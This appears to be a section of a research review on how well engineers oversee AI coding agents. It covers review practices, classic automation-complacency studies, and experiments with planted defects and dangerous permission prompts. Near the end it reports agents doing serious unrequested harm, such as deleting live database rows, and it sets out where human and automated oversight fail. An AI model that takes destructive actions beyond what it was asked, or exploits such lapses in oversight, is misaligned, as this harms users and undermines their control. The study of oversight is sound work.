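The researchers first counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that they made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. Next, they checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days of an AI-written pull request than within seven days of another one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, because developers who had just merged AI-written code were busier in general. The remaining difference of about 0.5 points is too small to mean much, and the researchers' own estimate of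 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

Neither measure changed, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in the quality of this company's software due to AI-written code. If thinner reviews had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would have had to undo or repair them within days, and at least one of the two measures should have changed.

The measures are much worse at detecting silent defects. A double charge that happens only on slow connections might take two months to produce enough complaints for anybody to investigate. A different engineer might then fix it by adding a few lines, perhaps in a different repository, instead of reverting the original change, and neither measure would count it. The measures also can't detect code that works today but will be hard to change next year. And since authors opened a bug fix within a week of nearly half of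 all merges, a moderate number of additional defects could easily go unnoticed.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can also mislead, because it can fall even when engineers are undoing more changes than before, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. Reverts per developer did rise, to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

However, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Agents may have helped engineers clear a backlog of old bugs, or the engineers may have been repairing new ones. The count may also have risen because AI tools write more regular titles, which make bug fixes easier for researchers to recognise. He and colleagues had no records from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

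Another possibility is that the lost reviews caught few defects. The share of pull requests that received only an approval without comments stayed at about half, so the lost reviews were those with written comments. If most of those comments concerned only names or code layout, the company lost little protection against defects. But code review also teaches engineers about each other's work, and counting reverts doesn't measure any loss of that learning. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed.

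### Who reviews agents' work in public projects

Public code on GitHub provides evidence beyond single companies. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23%, leaving 16% with any visible human participation.

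Those figures reflect the projects as much as the agents. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found that people had visibly taken part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by humans. The study also counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so it misses anyone who read the code and approved it without commenting. By that standard, most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied would have lacked human review even before the surge.

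The larger difference was in what people did when they took part. Among reviewed pull requests in these shared projects, people did all the reviewing for 25% of human-written ones but only 8% of agent-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who writes such a comment is partly supervising the author and partly judging the result. A manager who measures independent checking by counting human comments would therefore overestimate how much agents' work receives.

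A few very active contributors may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public repositories for AI research and development from early 2024 to mid-2026. The review rate for pull requests without signs of AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with such signs was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. These results are consistent with most engineers getting their AI-written code reviewed much as before, while a few produce more than their colleagues can read.

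### Who pays for the review

An author can now produce a large pull request in minutes, but a reviewer may still need an hour to understand it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this imbalance. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58% described the rise as moderate or significant.

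Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a code change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a refactor, which restructures code and should not change its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept the change from a human author but only 19.7% if AI had written it. For documentation, the figure fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. Few were likely to accept security-sensitive code from either, with 8.4% accepting it from a human and 5.4% from AI. The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

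The large drop for refactors makes sense because a refactor must leave the code's behaviour unchanged, and tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. For the rest, the reviewer relies on the author's understanding of the code, which may be missing when an agent wrote the pull request.

Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work that falls to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. Many respondents now refuse to do this work. Two thirds require AI-written changes to pass their tests before starting a review, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague, generic AI-written description (65%).

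Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having work shifted onto them. One called it unfair when a pull request "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Others said they now check such code for safety and no longer try to teach its author anything. More respondents (61%) said AI use was acceptable when the person submitting the code visibly understood it and stood behind it, so the complaint is less about AI than about authors who skip their share of the checking.

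Reviewers who distrust AI-written code don't necessarily review it more thoroughly. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also reports on 239 practitioners and may draw on the same survey, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, yet they described largely the same range of checks for each. Both papers rely on reviewers' own accounts, which may describe more careful reviews than they manage when tired.

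### The new work that engineers describe

Some engineers say supervising agents is already their main job. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 responses analyzed, 45% described doing familiar work faster. Another 37% described work that had been out of reach, such as a server specialist building a web page, or fixing old technical problems that nobody had found time for.

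Only 12% of the developers described work that exists because of AI. This work included directing and supervising agents (6.3% of all responses), building tools for agents or writing the background documents they rely on (4.8%), and setting the standards their work has to meet (2.7%). One respondent, whose team had AI write more than 90% of its code, described the team as "a protective layer, as a manager of agents". Another expected engineering to become mostly refining the criteria for success, with less attention to the code that meets them.

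The 12% probably understates how far the job has changed. The survey asked about new abilities, and few people would think of a longer review queue as one. The percentages also count answers rather than hours, so a developer who wrote about faster coding may still spend most afternoons reading what agents produced. But the survey had a response rate of about 9%, and nearly nine in ten respondents said that AI helped them a lot or quite a bit, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

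Some of the new opportunities developers described also involved review. One developer reported spending most of their time testing and reviewing agents' work, and was looking for ways to automate the testing. Another was building an AI tool to split large changes into smaller, logical groups for reviewers, because a colleague can now generate a pull request that touches 90 files.

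## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the total number tripled. Lack of time probably explains much of that. But an engineer who has enough time may also stop looking closely at an agent that has been right forty times in a row. Researchers have studied this tendency for decades, mostly in pilots and plant operators, and still disagree about how much of it is a failing and how much is a sensible use of attention.

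### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the operator's role in industrial plants where a computer runs the process. Designers may automate because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave the operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be hard, such as noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and taking over.

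Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but the automation removes that practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. Someone who has spent a long time watching a computer do the job may have become a beginner again, and will probably have to step in just when the process is behaving strangely.

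The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. An engineer returning to an agent's session after an hour of other work has a similar problem, although the agent will usually wait while they catch up.

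Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring automation for several reasons. Their attention fades when little happens, and they don't watch a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A computer may also weigh too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

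Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Similarly, if a call to the payment company keeps failing and a coding agent adds code that ignores the error, the tests may pass while the fault remains.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by observations from industrial plants and other people's studies. Later experiments measured how often people miss failures in a system they are supposed to be watching.

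### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. It usually develops after the system has performed well for a while. An engineer who has received forty sound pull requests from an agent might skim the next one for a minute and approve it, even though the agent makes enough mistakes to justify a careful read.

Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An engineer might plan to test the payment code by cutting the connection, then skip the test because a reviewing agent commented that the code is safe to retry. This can happen on the first day with a new tool, before it has any record of success.

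The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who did much of the early work on automation bias, distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a security scanner reports nothing and the engineer overlooks card numbers in a log file. In an error of *commission*, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when an engineer deletes an "unused" database table on an agent's recommendation, although the records show that another program read the table that morning.

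The two concepts overlap when the error is an omission. The engineer who overlooked the card numbers may have taken the lack of a warning from the scanner as evidence that the file was safe, or may have hardly looked at the file. An observer would see the same mistake in both cases.

### How often people missed the failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel. An automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 88% or about 56%, and alternated between these two levels every ten minutes for others.

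After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four fifths among people whose automation varied in reliability. People did badly even when their automation consistently missed almost half of all malfunctions, so they may stop watching a system because it is consistent, even if it isn't very good.

People caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automated routine was. They were therefore able to detect the failures, and missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel, apparently because those tasks took their attention.

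In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students carry out a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that prompted them and others with only the gauges. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, participants using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported these error rates as a sign of the computer's "face credibility".

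The comparison of 41% with 3% is the stronger evidence, because both groups faced the same events. The 65% has no baseline, because nobody without the aid received a wrong instruction. The participants were also students, and no passengers were at risk.

Professional pilots made similar errors, though. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other indicators stayed normal. All the pilots who received the warning shut down the engine. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though none had appeared. If supervisors can remember evidence they never saw, their accounts of how carefully they checked something may be unreliable.

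Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong directions. Warning participants about automation bias in training made them less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss events. Mosier and colleagues (2001) repeated the comparison with professional crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Crews again did no better than individuals, and this time the training had no effect.

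This is discouraging for a team that relies on two people approving each agent-written change. However, the crew members sat side by side and saw the same displays at the same time. A second code reviewer can work separately and run different tests, and so has a better chance of finding something the first missed.

### Out of the loop

People who do notice that automation has failed may still struggle to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem*, studied this by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. As *Lessons Lost*, a paper on aviation automation, lists them, the experiment had five levels of automation:

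- With *no automation*, the person decides and acts alone.
- With *decision support*, the system recommends and the person decides.
- With *consensual AI*, the system acts if the person agrees.
- With *monitored AI*, the system acts unless the person vetoes it.
- With *full automation*, the system acts and the person has no say.

The researchers then made the expert system fail, so participants had to decide for themselves. They also measured participants' situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. People with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept made a big difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Participants had taken in the facts about as well as before but understood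 less of what they meant. Similarly, an engineer may read every line of code an agent has written without fully understanding it.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given job or covered later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They used rank correlations to show how each measure changed with the degree of automation, where +1 means the measure always rises with more automation and −1 means it always falls.

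| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to improve results when the system works and worsen them when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall further. The correlations measure how consistently the pattern appears but not how much performance people lose, because the method recorded only which differences were statistically significant. The correlation for workload was not quite significant.

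The loss seemed worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this line, automation's correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Coding agents are well past this line, so the finding would matter a lot if it is reliable. But only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. One was Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

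Researchers also disagree about whether such experiments can predict what happens in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results on simple tasks don't show how complex systems will behave. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experts responded differently, but only three of the experiments tested experts, too few to rule out a difference.

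Endsley has since described the problem as an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over. By this reasoning, better agents will cause fewer failures, but engineers will handle the remaining failures less well.

### Long watches and rare targets

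Attention also fades during a long watch, even when a person has nothing else to do, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and to report the occasional double step. Their miss rate rose by about ten percentage points after the first half hour, then rose more slowly. They still caught most of the double steps after two hours, so Bainbridge overstated the effect when she wrote, relying on Mackworth's work, that effective attention to a display on which little happens is impossible beyond about half an hour. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of an agent's dangerous actions still doesn't provide much protection.

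*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on armoured vehicle crews, also concludes that people are not well suited to watching for infrequent signals, especially after disrupted sleep. An engineer who follows an agent's log for an hour is doing the same kind of watching.

Reading a pull request is a different task, because the engineer actively searches something that stays still. People also miss more in this kind of search when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Participants could take as long as they liked, but they decided more quickly that nothing was there when tools were rare.

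Some of those misses were probably slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Code review is probably more like searching the harder images, since a reviewer who misses a double charge doesn't immediately realize it, as someone who pressed the wrong button might.

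If this carries over to code, reviewers will be more likely to miss each mistake when an agent makes fewer of them. Suppose an agent improves from 50 silent defects per hundred changes to one, and reviewers' miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, as in the image experiment. The number of defects that get through still falls from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred changes, so the software is better even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects.

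### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias have much the same cause. People have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling, especially when they have other tasks to do. If they notice nothing going wrong, they come to believe that it is safe to look away, and they do so for longer the next time. Noticing a failure can reverse this process.

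This explains why participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study became complacent only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Research on driving fits this explanation too. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who took up other activities were less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually. Drivers can take up such activities in a highly automated car, but adaptive cruise control still requires them to watch the road.

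Attention can fail in two ways when people follow wrong advice. Some never look at the information that contradicts it. Others look, but the information doesn't register because their mind is elsewhere or they have already accepted the advice. This second group would look careful in a recording of what they opened and for how long.

The confidence a system expresses also affects how much people check its decisions. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people were more likely to accept a wrong decision from an automated decision maker when it expressed high confidence, and they examined fewer pieces of information before doing so.

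Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. The crew experiments suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, because training did reduce one kind of error among students. But if the cause is competition for attention, telling engineers to be careful shouldn't help much while they are busy with other work, and they delegate largely to make time for that work.

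### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that most of this research never shows that people checked too little. A person who divides attention among several tasks will miss some failures even with the best possible checking schedule, and checking more often than that wastes time. A missed failure therefore doesn't show complacency by itself. Researchers have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would check and then show that the person checked less.

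For example, an agent on a long task might take a wrong turn about once every 40 hours of running. Each hour it continues in the wrong direction adds an hour of repairs for the engineer. A check takes three minutes and always reveals a wrong turn.

If the engineer checks every *T* hours, the checks take 3/*T* minutes per hour of running. On average, a wrong turn happens halfway between two checks, so it wastes *T*/2 hours. Spread over 40 hours, that is 0.75*T* minutes per hour. The ideal interval minimizes the sum of checking time and wasted time.

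| Time between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Repairs, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 hours | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 8 hours | about 0.4 | about 6 | about 6.4 |

The engineer should check every two hours, even though the agent will have been going the wrong way for an hour on average when a check finds a problem. Accepting that delay isn't complacency, but checking only every eight hours is, and it about doubles the total cost.

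In general, the best interval between checks is the square root of 2*c*/(*rw*), where *c* is the time a check takes, *r* is the number of wrong turns per hour and *w* is the repair time caused by each hour in the wrong direction. Because of the square root, an agent that is four times as reliable needs half as many checks, rather than a quarter. More serious errors require more checks. If the shop was charging customers twice, and each hour in the wrong direction caused sixteen hours of repairs, the engineer should check every half hour.

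The calculation depends on the agent's true error rate, but engineers know only about the errors they have found. An engineer who has noticed one in four of the agent's errors would estimate one every 160 hours and check every four hours. That is reasonable given what the engineer has seen, but too infrequent for the true error rate, so undetected errors can make even a rational supervisor complacent.

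Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens the 1993 experiment more than the work on automation bias. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't tell participants how many steering errors a missed malfunction was worth, so nobody can calculate the ideal rate of checking for their task. Still, it would be odd if the ideal rate were so low for automation that missed almost half of all malfunctions. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants knew that the gauges were always right and could check them with a glance, so it is much harder to see following wrong instructions 65% of the time as a sensible way to save effort.

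Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to the test that Moray and Inagaki wanted. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, they used a simulated plant in which they knew exactly which readings a person had to check to verify the computer's diagnosis of a fault. Participants typically checked fewer. But even an ideal supervisor might not fully verify every diagnosis, so the result doesn't settle whether participants checked too little.

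### From cockpits to coding agents

An engineer who supervises a coding agent works under many of the conditions that produced complacency in these experiments. The agent often succeeds, the engineer has other work, and the agent chooses and carries out its own actions.

The biggest difference is that engineers can usually inspect finished work before anyone uses it. A pilot may have seconds to respond to a failure, while a reviewer can take a break, rerun the payment code and ask a colleague. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. So the vigilance decrement and the difficulty of a sudden takeover should matter less for code review than for flying. Rare defects and misleading advice remain a problem, because an engineer can overlook a mistake in a finished file as easily as on a live display.

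Checking is also harder for the engineer in one respect. Participants in Skitka and colleagues' study could compare the computer's advice with accurate gauges next to it. An engineer reviewing a pull request has no such gauge and has to think of a test and run it. This takes longer than reading a gauge, so even an ideal supervisor would check less often.

Agents are also less consistent than most cockpit automation. At OpenAI, their success rate varied widely by type of task. Changing reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, so agents' frequent failures might do the same for engineers. But in that experiment, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the failures. Engineers whose agent sometimes crashes and sometimes produces silent defects may learn to watch for crashes rather than for defects.

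Cockpit automation also rarely gives long explanations, whereas an agent usually returns its work with a fluent summary of what it did and why the result should work. If people check less when a machine expresses confidence, as they did in the 1994 experiment, a confident summary could discourage the engineer from reading the code.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is too late if the agent has already deleted data or sent a message to customers. Permission prompts are meant to catch such actions first, but they put the engineer in a position much more like the pilot's. The prompts arrive while the engineer is busy with something else, nearly all of them are for harmless actions, and a wrong answer takes effect at once.

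## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI agents?

Engineers who supervise agents rarely find out how many mistakes they missed, because a silent defect looks just like good code and a reckless command may do no harm. To measure oversight, researchers therefore have to plant mistakes and count how many of them people catch. Two studies from 2026 did this with coding agents. People missed most of the silent defects planted in finished code in one study, and most of the dangerous commands inserted into permission prompts in the other.

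### Silent defects in six short programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to use a coding agent to produce six short Python functions of the kind a gym's booking system might need. Participants read a list of requirements and asked the agent for the code. They could then read, edit or run the code on their own examples, or question the agent about it. Each function had to pass automated checks before they could hand it in. Participants couldn't see what the checks contained, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

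The researchers controlled what the agent produced, giving each participant two correct functions, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with an obvious defect that failed them. The order varied between participants. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed, then gave them the other three.

The silent defects were small. In the billing task, the code should have subtracted refunds from a member's total but ignored them. In the timetable task, the code had to merge overlapping bookings for the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

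Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They dealt with the obvious defects much more easily, because the failed check came with a comment pointing to the problem.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the function met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). A manager who asks an engineer "are you sure?" before merging a change would therefore learn very little about whether the change is correct.

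The 39% is an average over very different tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable defect. The overall rate would have been 46% without the timetable task and 32% without the billing task. The rate depends as much on the six defects as on the people, so it isn't an estimate of how many of an agent's mistakes engineers catch in general.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the fault

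Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code, running extra tests or asking the agent questions. *Effective oversight* is finding and fixing the defect.

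The three differed in the experiment. In 65 of the 71 cases (92%), participants showed behavioural oversight, meaning they did at least one thing to check the code beyond running the compulsory checks. Judged by results, oversight worked 39% of the time. A company that records whether a reviewer opened the file or ran a test is measuring behavioural oversight, and could get excellent figures even if its reviewers miss most silent defects.

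Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. However, people who tended to give high ratings weren't more thorough than people who tended to give low ones. Participants gave these ratings after each task, and finding a bug could itself make someone feel thorough, so the ratings may work less well as a warning before the code is merged.

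The researchers also looked for physical signs of attention, using smart glasses to track participants' eyes and a watch to measure their heart rate and breathing. None of these measurements reliably distinguished the tasks where people found the defect. Time spent not typing was a better indicator. Participants who fixed the defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures engagement by keystrokes would therefore rate the participants who missed the defect as more engaged.

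### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases, including how far the checking got in the 43 cases where the defect remained.

| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but a different one | 5 |
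| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants never looked into any specific way the code might be wrong. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the fault, and neither does asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but doesn't reveal it either, because the code handles cancellations correctly. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount reveals the fault immediately, because the total should be zero but isn't.

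Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a specific risk from the requirements, but in only 2 of the 31 cases where they didn't. So the hardest part seems to have been thinking of what could go wrong, as it was for the engineer in the payment repair example with the dropped connection. The comparison may exaggerate how much a good test helps, since a person who understands the task well is more likely both to think of the test and to understand the result.

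Some participants tried to hand the checking to the agent as well. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Using the agent's tests can work if the person knows what they cover, but the tests may repeat the agent's misreading of the task. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the requirements said capitalization shouldn't matter, but the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, so they tested a mix.

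### Skill, feedback and the effect of a visible failure

Participants who knew more Python caught more silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the idea that catching a mistake depends on understanding the code and the task, which people don't necessarily learn by delegating. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit of experience with agents.

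Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the defects people missed. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task (8.7 minutes on average), where almost everybody missed the defect, than on the billing task (6.1 minutes), where most people found it.

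Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to do any extra checking in the later tasks, but they recognised defects more often. The feedback they received halfway through may be the reason. One participant, after failing a task that had seemed to go well, began to suspect traps and checked more carefully. Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. If the feedback helped, engineers are less likely to improve this way in ordinary work, where nobody tells them soon afterwards which of the changes they approved contained a silent defect.

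Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check carefully again and that one success is enough to weaken this effect, much as in the classic experiments on complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after one with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. In earlier interviews with 12 other AI users, one said that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

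Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects when the obvious failure had not yet come up in that half of the experiment. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell far below it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so some of the gap probably reflects who they were. The researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### From short tasks to real pull requests

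Participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, and most rated their Python as intermediate. Professional engineers would presumably do better on the same tasks, given how much skill mattered. They also know their own codebase and have more to lose if they miss a mistake. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully.

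Real work is harder in other ways. Each participant had one function to check and a written list of everything it had to do. A nine-hundred-line pull request has much more code to check, and often nobody has written down the requirement that a mistake violates. A third of the study's tasks also contained a silent defect. As agents improve, defects will probably be rarer than that and so easier to overlook. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so the catch rate in real reviews could be higher or lower than 39%.

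The finding about confidence is better supported, because another experiment produced much the same result. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could check a few AI-written assertions instead of a whole program, which would save a lot of work if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

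A bad assertion can look convincing. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI-written assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, even though equal numbers are as close together as two numbers can be.

Each programmer saw ten assertions, some correct and some not. They judged 74% of the correct ones accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with an average confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both. They leaned heavily towards accepting assertions, but they did a little better than chance because they rejected 49% of the incorrect ones and only 26% of the correct ones.

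Comments that explained the assertions in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and they made programmers more confident than having no comment. The functions were short, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several years old, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's agents.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

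Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the test and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

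Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 89.6%. In this setting, the tester had to read every prompt to add about half a percentage point of protection.

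Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also looked less alarming to people. When two safeguards tend to fail on the same cases, the second gives less protection than its own success rate suggests.

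Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated check's performance did not change. Habit is a plausible explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

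### How much the comparison with the automated check proves

The testers were not working on their own projects. In a test environment, they may reasonably have assumed that there was nothing valuable to destroy and that their job was to get the coding task done. An engineer who sees a command to delete the company's customer database has stronger reasons to stop. The figure would probably be higher than 13.6% among engineers protecting their own work, but nobody has measured how much higher. It's also unclear how experienced the testers were, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and developers in its chart caption.

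Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how much harm the agent had done without the user explicitly asking for it. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, making it about 2.6 times as common with manual approval. The experiment found a much larger gap in the same direction, with people letting through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. However, the two ratios measure different things, and users in the real sessions chose their own mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

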